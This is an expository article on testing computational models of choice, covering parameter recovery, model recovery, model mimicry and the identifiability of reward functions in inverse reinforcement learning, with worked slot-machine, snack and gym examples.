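# Parameter recovery, model recovery and model mimicry when testing computational models of choice

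## Choice models and the assumptions of inverse reinforcement learning

Computational models of choice are formulas that predict what a person will pick. Psychologists, psychiatrists and economists fit them to recorded choices to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as how fast someone learns from a win or how much they dislike waiting. Fitting a formula produces estimates even when they are meaningless, so researchers have developed checks that use simulated data. In parameter recovery, a researcher generates artificial choices from a model with known settings, fits the same model to them and compares the estimates with the known settings. In model recovery, the researcher generates choices from each of several competing models and counts how often model comparison picks the one that generated the data. It can pick the wrong model when that model can reproduce data generated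 by another, which is called model mimicry.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a family of machine learning methods, is also an attempt to measure something unobservable. It infers an agent's reward function (roughly, what the agent wants) from what the agent does. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*) used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Stuart Russell and others have proposed IRL as a way for AI systems to learn human values. All IRL requires a rule that connects wants to actions, which Skalse and Abate (2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*) call the behavioural model.

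If the assumed choice rule is wrong, the inferred wants can be wrong too, even though the fit may still look good. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay for the Alignment Forum, imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that infers that this person loves boring tasks will predict 99% of the days correctly. A system that identifies the goal correctly but is slightly wrong about how the tasks lead to it could easily score lower.

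They also ran a small simulation in which Alice has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work and leaves it until the last day. One IRL model treated Alice as optimal apart from random noise. After she had spent six days relaxing, it assigned a very high probability to her caring less about finishing than about avoiding the work. When she did finish, the estimate returned roughly to its starting point, because the model could explain the whole sequence only as heavy noise. A second model, which allowed that Alice might overweight the present, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

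Behavioural misspecification occurs when the process that produced the behaviour is not the one the model assumes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the assumed model still implies a well-defined reward in that case, but this reward may not be the agent's.

### Two slot machines

The tools for catching such errors come mostly from work on much simpler choices. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) uses the example of a person who chooses between two slot machines 1,000 times. Machine 1 pays out with probability 0.2 and machine 2 with probability 0.8, but the player does not know these probabilities. A payout is worth 1 and a failure is worth 0.

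A choice model gives the probability of each possible choice, given the situation and some parameters, which are numbers that the formula leaves open and the researcher estimates from the data. One standard choice model for this task has two parts. The first is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which describes learning. After the player picks machine k on trial t and receives reward r, the value Q of that machine changes by a fraction of the surprise:

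Qₜ₊₁(k) = Qₜ(k) + α · (rₜ − Qₜ(k))

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. The second part is the softmax rule, which turns values into choice probabilities:

P(k) = exp(β · Q(k)) / Σⱼ exp(β · Q(j))

Here β is the inverse temperature, which sets how reliably the player picks the machine with the higher value. At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the player almost always picks the higher-valued machine.

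People also tend to repeat themselves, whatever the outcome. A choice kernel captures this with a running record, CK, of how often the player has recently picked each machine:

CKₜ₊₁(k) = CKₜ(k) + α꜀ · (aₜ(k) − CKₜ(k))

The term aₜ(k) is 1 if the player picked machine k on that trial and 0 otherwise. A softmax with its own inverse temperature β꜀ then turns the record into probabilities, and the model does not use reward.

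Wilson and Collins use α = 0.1 and β = 5 in their simulations. Both machines start at value 0, so the player is equally likely to choose either one on the first trial. If the player picks machine 2 and wins, the surprise is 1 − 0 = 1, the value of machine 2 rises to 0.1, and the probability of picking it again is exp(0.5) / (exp(0.5) + exp(0)), or about 0.62. If the player instead follows the choice kernel, with α꜀ = 0.1 and β꜀ = 3, the record for machine 2 also rises to 0.1, and the probability of a repeat is about 0.57.

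Those two numbers differ only because the inverse temperatures do. With β꜀ = 5 the kernel would also give 0.62, and the two models would make identical predictions through any unbroken run of wins on machine 2. Only a loss would separate them. If the first play had lost, the learner's value for machine 2 would have stayed at 0 and its next choice would again have been 50/50, while the habit-driven player would still lean towards repeating its choice. Wilson and Collins also describe a four-parameter model that adds the two tendencies inside one softmax.

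### Fitting, and paying for extra parameters

The likelihood of a model is the probability it gives to the choices the player actually made. Multiplying a thousand probabilities produces a number too small for a computer to handle well, so researchers add up logarithms instead:

LL(θ) = Σₜ ln P(cₜ | earlier choices and outcomes, θ)

θ stands for all the parameters together and cₜ for the choice on trial t. If the player in the example picks machine 2 again after winning, the log-likelihood of the first two choices is ln 0.5 + ln 0.62, or about −1.17. Maximum-likelihood fitting searches for the parameter values that make this sum as high as possible.

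It would be natural to compare models by their best log-likelihoods, but a model with more parameters will almost always win that contest. Wilson and Collins give the extreme case of a "model" with one parameter per choice, namely the choice the person made. It fits perfectly and predicts nothing about any other situation. One remedy is to test each model on data held back from the fitting. Another is to charge for parameters, as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does:

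BIC = k · ln(n) − 2 · LL

In this formula, k is the number of free parameters, n is the number of choices and LL is the best log-likelihood. A lower score is better. With 1,000 choices, each parameter adds about 6.9 points, so the four-parameter model scores better than plain Rescorla-Wagner learning only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 6.9. The BIC penalizes the number of parameters but ignores how the model's equations use them, so a flexible model can imitate its rivals without a larger penalty.

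### From single choices to sequences

IRL usually deals with choices that have consequences for later choices. The standard description is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution over states, a transition function τ giving the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function R(s, a, s′) for moving from state s to state s′ by action a, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward loses value by the factor γ for each step of delay, so the total for a whole path is

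G = Σₜ γᵗ · R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

With γ = 0.9, for example, a reward of 10 three steps away is worth 7.29 now. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a good policy for a given reward function, whereas IRL is the problem of inferring the reward function from a policy or a sample of its actions. Often more than one reward function fits.

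Most IRL methods rest on one of three behavioural models. All of them use the value of an action over the long run. Write Q⋆(s, a) for the expected discounted reward of taking action a in state s and acting optimally ever after:

Q⋆(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ · maxₐ′ Q⋆(s′, a′)]

The simplest model is optimality, which assumes that the person always takes an action with the highest Q⋆. It is brittle because it assigns probability zero to even a single slip. Unless several actions tie for best, it also assigns probability zero to two people acting differently in the same situation.

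Boltzmann rationality softens this by applying the softmax rule to Q⋆:

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q⋆(s, a)) / Σᵦ exp(β · Q⋆(s, b))

where the sum runs over all the actions b open to the person. This is the slot-machine formula with different values in it. The slot-machine player's values come from past payouts, whereas Q⋆ comes from solving the whole decision problem in advance.

Causal entropy maximisation gives the person a different objective, in which randomness itself earns something:

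E[Σₜ γᵗ · (R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + λ · H(π(sₜ)))]

H is the Shannon entropy of the policy in a state. It is zero when one action is certain and highest when all are equally likely, and the weight λ sets how much it counts. The solution is again a softmax with β = 1/λ, but it uses "soft" values, computed by replacing the maximum in the equation for Q⋆ with λ · ln Σ exp(Q/λ). A later state that offers two actions worth 1 each counts as 1 under Boltzmann rationality and, with λ = 1, as about 1.69 under causal entropy, so a person who follows the causal entropy model favours situations that leave several acceptable options open. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who takes the direct train rather than a slightly faster route on which a missed connection would have serious consequences. The two formulas are identical for one-off choices, which have no later states to value, so the models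 cannot be distinguished from such choices, however many are observed.

Economists derived the same soft values from a different assumption. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the person always takes the best action, but each action carries a bonus or penalty that the observer cannot see. If those hidden terms follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, the choices look to the observer exactly like a softmax. The same formula can therefore describe people who always choose the best action as well as people who make mistakes.

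### What the standard models claim about people

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) changes the equation behind Q⋆ one piece at a time, which helps show how many separate claims the equation contains.

- The softmax models describe errors as noise. The chance of a mistake depends only on how much worse the option is, and one β covers every situation. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, object that human errors are more systematic than this, and give the example of a daily smoker who wants to quit. In one of their constructed cases an agent eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model with noise alone infers a preference for doughnuts. Their model, which allows for temptation, gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café.

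- The planning horizon is unlimited, because Q⋆ takes in every later step. Chan and colleagues simulate a planner who looks only h steps ahead. Such a planner may walk to a small nearby reward simply because the large one is out of view, and an IRL method that assumes a full horizon will conclude that the small reward is nearly as good.

- Discounting is exponential. Two payments a day apart then keep the same ranking however far off they both are. Skalse and Abate cite extensive behavioural research that favours hyperbolic discounting, under which value falls with delay d as, for instance, 1/(1 + d). With d in days, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow (100 against 55), but $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days (3.44 against 3.23). When day 30 comes, the person changes their mind.

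- The person's beliefs are correct: they know the state they are in and the odds of what follows. Someone who walks to a café that has already closed breaks this claim, and Steinhardt and Evans note that IRL would then credit them with wanting a walk. The mismatch can also sit on the observer's side. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point to healthcare records that omit something the clinician saw, so that a near-optimal decision looks like a poor one.

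- Rewards and policy stay fixed. The slot-machine player already violates the second half of this, since she faces the same two machines on every trial and her choice probabilities shift as she learns. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), even earlier work that set out to model imperfect people mostly kept their policy constant over time.

One could add more. The models maximise expected reward, for example, which makes people neutral about risk, and often they aren't.

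Chan and colleagues tested how much it matters if one of these claims is false. They used simulated people, because nobody knows the true reward of real ones. They built 20 small random decision problems with 64 candidate reward functions each, gave the simulated people one bias at a time, and ran IRL on the assumption of Boltzmann rationality with β = 10. The inferences were so poor that it could be better to ignore the behaviour and keep the initial guess about the reward. More encouragingly, a model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than the Boltzmann assumption. Skalse and Abate prove a similarly worrying result for mild errors in the discount factor or the transition function. Neither study identifies which biases real people have in a given task, which requires human data and a way of knowing whether the data could have revealed the bias.

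### Why modellers began to demand simulations

Cognitive scientists ran into this second problem as modelling became popular. Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2016), in *Model fitting should not replace model simulation*, describe remarkable growth in the use of computational models of learning and decision-making over the previous decade. Researchers usually chose among models by how well they predicted the data. They rarely checked whether the chosen model, when simulated, would generate the behaviour that had prompted the study. This complaint is central to the published version, *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*. Meanwhile, psychology and neuroscience were going through what Palmeri (2019), in *On Testing and Developing Cognitive Models*, calls a "crisis of confidence", and proposals for stricter modelling practice were part of the response.

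Computational psychiatry uses such models to study mental illness, and researchers hope that a fitted parameter could serve as a test for an individual patient. Such a test is useless if the fitting cannot recover known parameter values. Hess, Iglesias and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Workflow for Generative Modeling in Computational Psychiatry*, stress that the usual data contain little information. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, and their task had 160 choices, so they added response times. They also report that the field had rarely applied a full set of checks. Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, still list recoverable parameters among the assumptions that researchers often leave implicit.

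An IRL reward function is a fitted parameter too, so the same checks apply to it. Put together from Wilson and Collins and from Hess and colleagues, and adapted to the test of a behavioural model, the order is roughly this:

1. Write the behavioural model and its serious rivals as formulas, and design a task in which they should lead to different behaviour.
2. Simulate each model in that task. If the simulated people all behave alike, change the task.
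3. Run parameter recovery on each model, over the range of values that real people are likely to have.
4. Run model recovery on the whole set, and measure how far the models can imitate one another.
5. Fit the models to human choices and compare them, with a penalty for complexity or on data held back from the fitting.
6. Simulate the fitted winner and see whether it shows the patterns in the human data (a posterior predictive check).

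Steps 2 to 4 need no participants, so a failure there wastes only computer time. Hess and colleagues did use some human data early on, from a pilot group of 20 people, to choose plausible starting assumptions for the parameters. They kept the data from the other 59 people for the main analysis.

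## Stating an assumption so that data can contradict it

An assumption about behaviour is testable only if some behaviour would contradict it. Boltzmann rationality gives an exact probability for every action only once the reward function is specified, and in IRL the reward function is unknown. If the researcher may choose any reward for any action in any state, almost any behaviour counts as Boltzmann-rational.

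### A reward for every policy

Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability. Set γ = 0 and β = 1, and let the reward for each action be the logarithm of the probability with which the person takes it:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s)

With γ = 0 the future counts for nothing, so Q⋆(s, a) is simply r(s, a). The softmax rule then gives

P(a | s) = exp(log π(a | s)) / Σᵦ exp(log π(b | s)) = π(a | s)

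because the probabilities in the denominator sum to 1. The fit is perfect, and it would have been perfect for any other policy.

A realistic γ does not help. Subtract from each reward the logarithm of the probability of the person's favourite action in that state:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) − maxᵦ log π(b | s)

The favourite action now earns 0 in every state and the others earn less. For example, if someone takes three routes with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the routes earn 0, −1.25 and −1.95. Nobody can earn more than 0 in total, so the best attainable future is worth 0 from every state. The γ term in the equation for Q⋆ is therefore 0 for any γ, and the softmax again returns π. Skalse and Abate (2023) state in a footnote to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in general, every policy without zero probabilities is the softmax of some Q-function, and every Q-function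 corresponds to some reward.

Under causal entropy maximisation with λ = 1, log π works as the reward for every γ, because the soft value of each state is then log Σ π = log 1 = 0. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* starts its method from this trivial solution.

In Steinhardt and Evans's simulation, Alice relaxes for eight days and works on the ninth. If the state includes the day, a reward for relaxing on days 1 to 8 and for working on day 9 makes her Boltzmann-rational, and her behaviour no longer counts as procrastination. The assumption of Boltzmann rationality then excludes almost nothing except behaviour that depends on something outside the state. The slot-machine player who learns from her wins would contradict it, but only until the researcher adds her past wins to the state.

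### What the choices leave open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain by counting why a policy does not determine a unique reward function. With n states and k actions, the reward function has n·k values. The policy supplies only n·(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves n values undetermined, one per state. With 10 states and 3 actions, for example, there are 30 unknown rewards and 20 observable numbers, so 10 values remain undetermined.

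They also prove what the free values are. Under causal entropy maximisation, assign any value v(s) to each state. Exactly one reward function then produces both the observed policy and those values:

r(s, a) = λ · log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · Σ τ(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

The choices show how attractive an action is overall, but not how much of that comes from its immediate reward and how much from the situation it leads to.

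This count takes γ and the person's beliefs about transitions as known, but Rawat and Rust treat them as unknowns too. In the example, that adds one discount factor and 270 independent transition probabilities, for a total of 301 unknowns against 20 observations. (Their survey says "more equations than unknowns", which reverses the two.) They credit several earlier papers, including Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), with proving that choices do not identify this whole structure. As shown above, the same reward function reproduced the policy at every discount factor γ, so no amount of data on that policy can reveal how patient the person is. Economists often assume a value for γ.

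The inverse temperature β has a similar problem, because choices determine only the product of β and the reward scale. Doubling every reward doubles every Q⋆, and halving β then restores the original choice probabilities. This does little harm to IRL. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong β, unlike a wrong γ or transition function, does not change how the inferred reward ranks policies. In a test, however, data cannot contradict "β = 2" until rewards have units, such as dollars.

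Some changes to the reward are invisible because they cancel over time. In potential shaping, a researcher picks any number Φ(s) for each state and sets

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let γ be 0.9 and let Φ be 5 at the railway station and 0 elsewhere. A commuter then gains 4.5 on reaching the station and loses 5 on leaving it one step later. Discounted to the moment of arrival, the loss is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which cancels the gain, so this commuter behaves exactly like one who feels nothing about stations. If both commuters discounted by 0.5 instead, with the same rewards, the discounted loss would be only 2.5 and they could choose differently.

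### Hyperbolic discounting has the same gap

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that replacing exponential discounting, which describes people badly, leaves the rewards as underdetermined as before and gives the modeller an extra decision to make.

In their example, a person decides whether to join a gym. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising −16, the benefit that follows 30, and going home 0. At the start, with hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, buying and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is more than going home. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is now better.

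This person's behavior depends on how they handle the conflict. A resolute person sticks to the original plan, buys and exercises. A naive person buys, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees the change of mind and never buys. The assumption that people discount hyperbolically therefore gives no definite prediction about whether this person will buy or exercise until the researcher specifies which type they are.

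Even then, a model whose rewards are free parameters can fit the result by adjusting them. Someone who buys a gym membership and goes home could equally be a naive hyperbolic discounter or an exponential discounter who likes owning a membership and dislikes exercise. Skalse and Abate prove that, in tasks that end after a limited number of steps, the softmax versions of the naive and sophisticated models each leave one free number per state in the reward. They construct the alternative rewards by working backwards from the end of the task, and the same procedure yields a reward for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability.

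Skalse and Abate prove a stronger result for nearly all such tasks. Suppose two discount functions disagree about how much value a reward loses in its first step of delay. Then for any reward the person might have, there is another that produces the same behaviour under the person's own discounting but different behaviour under the other discount function. Unlimited data on the person's behaviour would not distinguish these two rewards, even if the person's choice rule were known exactly. Skalse and Abate conclude that inverse reinforcement learning alone may be insufficient for people who discount non-exponentially. But the theorem also covers two exponential discounters with different discount factors, so the problem comes at least as much from leaving the reward unrestricted as from hyperbolic discounting.

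### Reward and planner

So far the choice rule has been fixed and only the reward has been free to vary. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) let both vary. They call the choice rule a planner, meaning a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy, because a planner can ignore its input and always return the observed policy.

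They list three degenerate explanations that fit any deterministic policy:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the behaviour regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, and greedily takes the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets −1 for doing exactly what they do, and greedily takes the lowest.

More generally, if a planner and a reward function fit the observed choices, so does the negative of that reward function with a planner that reverses the reward's sign. Their poker example makes this somewhat plausible. A player with a strong hand calls. She may want the money and have inferred from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and have inferred from his confident play that he holds the one hand that beats hers. The two reward functions are negatives of each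 other.

Scientists usually deal with silly explanations by preferring simple ones, and most of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is about why this fails. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. A short extra program can compute the policy from the simplest planner-reward pair that fits, then repackage that policy as any of the three degenerate pairs. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a short program, so a sensible reward and its negative are about equally simple.

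What counts as "slightly" depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the true pair has a one-character name and every other pair takes an enormous program to write. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by calling a language reasonable only if the repackaging is short in it, and they leave "short" to intuition. That restriction seems fair, since ordinary languages can reverse a sign in one line, but the result depends on assuming it.

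They also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, so that choosing the simplest pair would mean choosing a wrong one. They argue that a realistic account of human bias needs many numbers (for example, to explain why anchoring, the pull of irrelevant figures on what people will pay, seems stronger for chocolate than for wine), that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple recipe despite a very long search. Even if the conjecture is false, the true pair only ties with the degenerate ones on simplicity. The case that simplicity cannot identify the true pair is therefore much stronger than the case that it favours a wrong one.

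Penalising computing time as well as length, or limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward, does not help either. They say it would help to make "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner, which observation alone cannot supply. The argument covers every possible planner and reward, so it does not apply to a comparison between a few explicitly specified choice rules in a task that restricts the reward.

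### Restrictions that make the assumption testable

An assumption can make the reward function unique and still leave the model untestable. The standard fix in economics is to assume an anchor action, an action in each state whose reward the researcher claims to know, such as zero for doing nothing. This supplies the n missing numbers, so exactly one reward function fits each possible policy, and no behaviour can contradict the model. Rawat and Rust warn that if the anchor is wrong, the model will fit perfectly and the rewards will be false. A testable assumption must leave fewer adjustable numbers than an anchor action does, so that most policies fit no permitted reward function.

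The strictest way to make the assumption testable is to fix the rewards by paying people. If a $1 advantage in expected payout draws 73% of someone's choices, the softmax rule predicts that a $2 advantage will draw 88%. Payment also rules out the planner that ignores its input, because that planner predicts no change in behaviour when the payments change. But this method relies on the strong assumption that people value only the payment and value every dollar equally. A player who tries the worse machine out of boredom contradicts it, and so does one for whom the second dollar matters less than the first. Either might still follow the softmax rule perfectly for what they really want. Known rewards can also make it possible to infer people's beliefs from their choices. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis servers that set the reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing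 it. With some restrictions on the form of the servers' beliefs, their choice of serve direction then revealed how they thought each serve affected their chances of winning.

A looser restriction leaves rewards unknown but requires them to depend only on the state, not on the action. Two actions with the same odds of leading to each next state must then be equally likely to be chosen. If two lifts go to the same floor equally fast and someone nearly always takes the left one, the model is wrong. This restriction assumes that actions themselves involve no effort or fares and that habit plays no part. Rawat and Rust think economic applications rarely satisfy it.

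Observing the same person in several environments adds equations without adding unknown rewards. Cao and colleagues prove, for causal entropy maximisation, that two discount factors or two sufficiently different transition functions can fix the reward up to a constant. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give a checkable condition for "sufficiently different". They write the difference between the two policies as n·k linear equations in the 2n unknown state values, n for each environment. The reward is unique up to a constant exactly when the matrix of that system has rank 2n − 1. They caution that small errors in the estimated transitions can change the rank.

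For a test, having more equations than unknowns matters more than having a unique solution. With 10 states and 3 actions, two environments supply 40 independent probabilities, while a shared reward has only 29 values that affect behaviour. The assumption that the person wants the same things in both environments and uses the same choice rule with the same β therefore implies 11 relations between the two sets of choices, and data can contradict any of them. Rolland and colleagues show that if the state includes something the person cannot influence, such as the weather, no number of environments will fully identify the reward. For example, a bonus for sunny days doesn't affect the person's choices, because they collect it whatever they do.

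Economists have a much older test of this type. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, sets out Afriat's theorem, which gives the exact conditions under which purchases at several sets of prices are consistent with maximising one utility function. Suppose someone with $10 buys five cakes when cakes cost $2 and teas $1, and five teas when the prices are swapped. Each time, they could have bought the other option and had $5 left to spend. No fixed utility function that increases with every good allows both purchases. Without the condition that more is better, no purchases could contradict the assumption, because a constant utility function makes every purchase optimal. If any increasing utility function fits a finite set of purchases, a continuous and concave one fits too, so such data cannot contradict the added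 assumptions of continuity and concavity.

Researchers can also vary something that changes beliefs but not wants. Suppose a commuter chooses between a train and a bus, and an announcement gives the chance that the train is late. Arriving on time and arriving late each have a fixed, unknown value, so the value of the train falls in a straight line as the chance of delay rises. So do the log odds of taking it, which are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of taking the train and the probability of not taking it. If the commuter takes the train 88% of the time when the chance of delay is 0.1 and 73% of the time when it is 0.3, they must take it 50% of the time when it is 0.5. This assumes that the commuter believes the announcement and that hearing it does not change how much they mind being late. When nobody announces the probabilities, researchers often assume that people's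 beliefs match the true ones, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption.

### A test without known rewards

The simplest test of this kind needs three options and no payments. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two of three snacks, A, B and C. Nobody knows what the snacks are worth to them, but assume that each has one fixed value V. For a pair, the softmax rule becomes

ln [P(A over B) / P(B over A)] = β · (V(A) − V(B))

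Rawat and Rust use the same relation, with Q in place of V, as the first step in recovering values from sequential choices. Since the right-hand side is a difference, log odds add:

log odds(A over C) = log odds(A over B) + log odds(B over C)

If the person picks A over B 73% of the time, the log odds are ln(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99. If they also pick B over C 73% of the time, the log odds for A over C must be about 1.99, which is a probability of 0.88.

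The prediction comes entirely from the assumption that each snack has one fixed value. Under that assumption, only two of the three value differences are free, so the first two probabilities determine the third. If the model instead treats each pair as a separate state with free rewards, A may be worth one amount beside B and another beside C. All three differences are then free and can match any three probabilities.

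Suppose the person picks A over C only 75% of the time, over enough choices to rule out chance. The data must come from one person, because averages over several people who each obey the rule need not obey it. This result contradicts the combination of fixed values, softmax noise and a single β for all pairs. It does not contradict the ranking of A above B above C, or the weaker idea that people choose the better option more often than the worse one, so it casts doubt on how strongly the person prefers A to C more than on whether they do. The weaker idea is enough for some purposes. Skalse and Abate (2023) prove that IRL based on Boltzmann rationality still finds the right optimal policy if the person's most frequent actions in each state are the best ones and no action has zero probability, although it can rank the other policies wrongly.

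The researcher still has to work out which part of the combination failed. Replacing the softmax with normally distributed noise only moves the prediction from 0.88 to 0.89, so the exact shape of the noise is unlikely to be the cause, but lapses of attention could be. A person with fixed values who guesses on half the trials, and on the rest follows a softmax that prefers A to B and B to C 96% of the time, will choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% and A over C 75%. To check for lapses, the researcher can add some choices with an obvious answer, such as one snack against two of the same. A person who guesses half the time will get about a quarter of those wrong.

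### A template

A researcher should write down the following before collecting data, because afterwards it is easy to decide that a failed prediction was never part of the assumption. The right-hand column shows the template filled in for the snack test.

| Entry | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption under test | The formula, with every free parameter and its range | Softmax over V(A), V(B) and V(C), with one β above 0 |
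| Limits on the reward | What the reward may depend on, and why | The snack only, whatever it is paired with |
| Rivals | Other formulas, and what each predicts in the same task | The same softmax with guessing on a fraction of trials; a separate β for each pair |
| Auxiliary assumptions | What the prediction needs but the test is not about, and a check on each | The person attends (obvious choices); tastes stay constant (repeat the first pair at the end) |
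| Result that counts against it | A number or pattern, with the margin for chance | Log odds for A over C differ from the sum of the other two by more than sampling error allows |
| What would survive | The weaker claims that this result leaves untouched | A ranks above B and B above C |

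## Parameter recovery

Suppose a researcher runs the snack test with 100 choices for each pair. The softmax rule predicts log odds of 1.99 for A over C, but the person's choices give 1.10. Whether this gap counts against the rule depends on how precisely log odds can be estimated from 100 choices. For most choice models, researchers can only learn how precise an estimate is by simulating people with known parameters and checking how well the fitting recovers them. The snack test is simple enough that a formula gives the precision, and the formula also shows how an estimate can fail.

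### How precisely 100 choices measure β

Let a person choose n times between two options whose values differ by a known amount d, and suppose they pick the better one k times. Under the softmax rule, the probability of picking the better option is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)). The maximum-likelihood estimate is the β at which p equals the observed share k/n:

β̂ = ln(k / (n − k)) / d

Someone else with the same β would get a slightly different k by chance. The standard error is the typical size of the resulting error in β̂, and it is roughly

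SE ≈ 1 / (d · √(n · p · (1 − p)))

With 100 choices, a value difference of d = 1 and an inverse temperature of β = 1, the probability p of choosing the higher-valued option is 0.73, and the standard error of the estimate of β is about 0.23. The number of times that option is chosen, k, typically falls between 69 and 77, which gives estimates of β from 0.80 to 1.21. Halving the standard error takes four times as many choices.

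In the snack test, each of the three log odds has a standard error of about 0.23. The difference between the third and the sum of the other two is 0.89, with a standard error of about 0.39. That is 2.3 standard errors from zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 25 choices per pair, the same difference would be only 1.1 standard errors from zero and would be very weak evidence against chance.

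When β is 8, the person picks the worse option about once in 3,000 choices, so about 97% of data sets with 100 choices contain no error. In those data sets a higher β always fits better, and the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. In the other 3%, a single error gives an estimate of ln 99, or about 4.6, and further errors lower it, so no set of 100 choices can produce an estimate near 8.

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, points out that any softmax model with known values has this problem when every choice is the best one, and that a prior (a distribution of plausible values chosen before seeing the data) makes the estimate finite. But the prior then largely determines the estimate. An error-free data set has a probability of 0.97 when β is 8 and practically 1 when β is 20, so it provides little evidence for one value over the other.

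Options that are closer in value produce more errors, and this helps with consistent people:

| True β | Data sets without an error (d = 1) | Standard error (d = 1) | Standard error (d = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost none | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1% | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 51% | estimate often infinite | 0.86 |
| 8 | 97% | estimate usually infinite | 1.21 |

The smaller difference makes β = 8 measurable but triples the error for β = 1. If nobody knows how consistent the participants will be, a mixture of differences is safer.

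### The procedure

In a learning model every choice depends on earlier choices and payouts, so there is rarely a usable formula for the error. The recovery procedure replaces it with simulation:

1. Choose the true values. Wilson and Collins recommend the range found in the human data if the researcher has already fitted them, or else the range in published studies. For an entirely new model, they advise simulating as wide a range as possible.
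2. Simulate the exact experiment, with the same number of choices, the same options and the same payout probabilities that the participants will face.
3. Refit the model with the same code that will fit the human data. The search for the best parameters can stop at a local peak of the likelihood, so the code should start it from several points and keep the best result.
4. Plot the estimates against the true values, with one plot for each parameter.
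5. Report the bias, the error, the interval coverage and the correlations among the estimates.

Bias is the average of the estimate minus the true value. The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared difference, so it includes both bias and random scatter. Coverage is the share of simulations in which the reported interval contains the true value, which should be about 90% for a 90% interval. In one of Helzner's recovery studies, 45 of 50 such intervals contained the true inverse temperature.

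Correlations among the estimates show which parameters can compensate for each other. In the slot-machine example, the log odds of a repeat after the first win were α · β = 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. A player with α = 0.5 and β = 1 has the same log odds. After a second win, the log odds rise to 0.95 for the first player and 0.75 for the second, but the two may still be hard to tell apart in a short or noisy experiment. If the simulated values of α and β were unrelated and the estimates are correlated, the fitting has produced the correlation. A researcher who found the same correlation in human data could easily mistake it for a fact about people.

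Wilson and Collins ran the procedure on their two slot machines. They drew α uniformly between 0 and 1 and β from an exponential distribution with mean 10, simulated 1,000 choices, and refitted the model by maximum likelihood. They repeated this 1,000 times with new values. The estimates agreed fairly well with the true values, but those of β were most accurate when β was between 1 and 10. Outside that range, the estimates of α were also worse. At a low β, choices barely depend on the learned values, so they carry little information about the learning. At a high β, errors are too rare. With β = 10 and learned values that differ by 0.6, as the two payout probabilities do, the player picks the worse machine about once in 400 choices.

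Nearly half of an exponential distribution with mean 10 lies outside the range from 1 to 10. This matters only if human players' parameter values also fall outside that range, so Wilson and Collins suggest repeating the test over the values fitted to real people. They also warn that poor recovery may simply be due to a bug in the code, which in their experience is fairly likely.

### Why a high correlation is not enough

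Many studies summarise recovery by the correlation r between true and estimated values, which does not measure bias. If every estimate of β were exactly half the true value, r would be 1, but the fitted model would predict that a person who picks the better of two options 88% of the time does so only 73% of the time.

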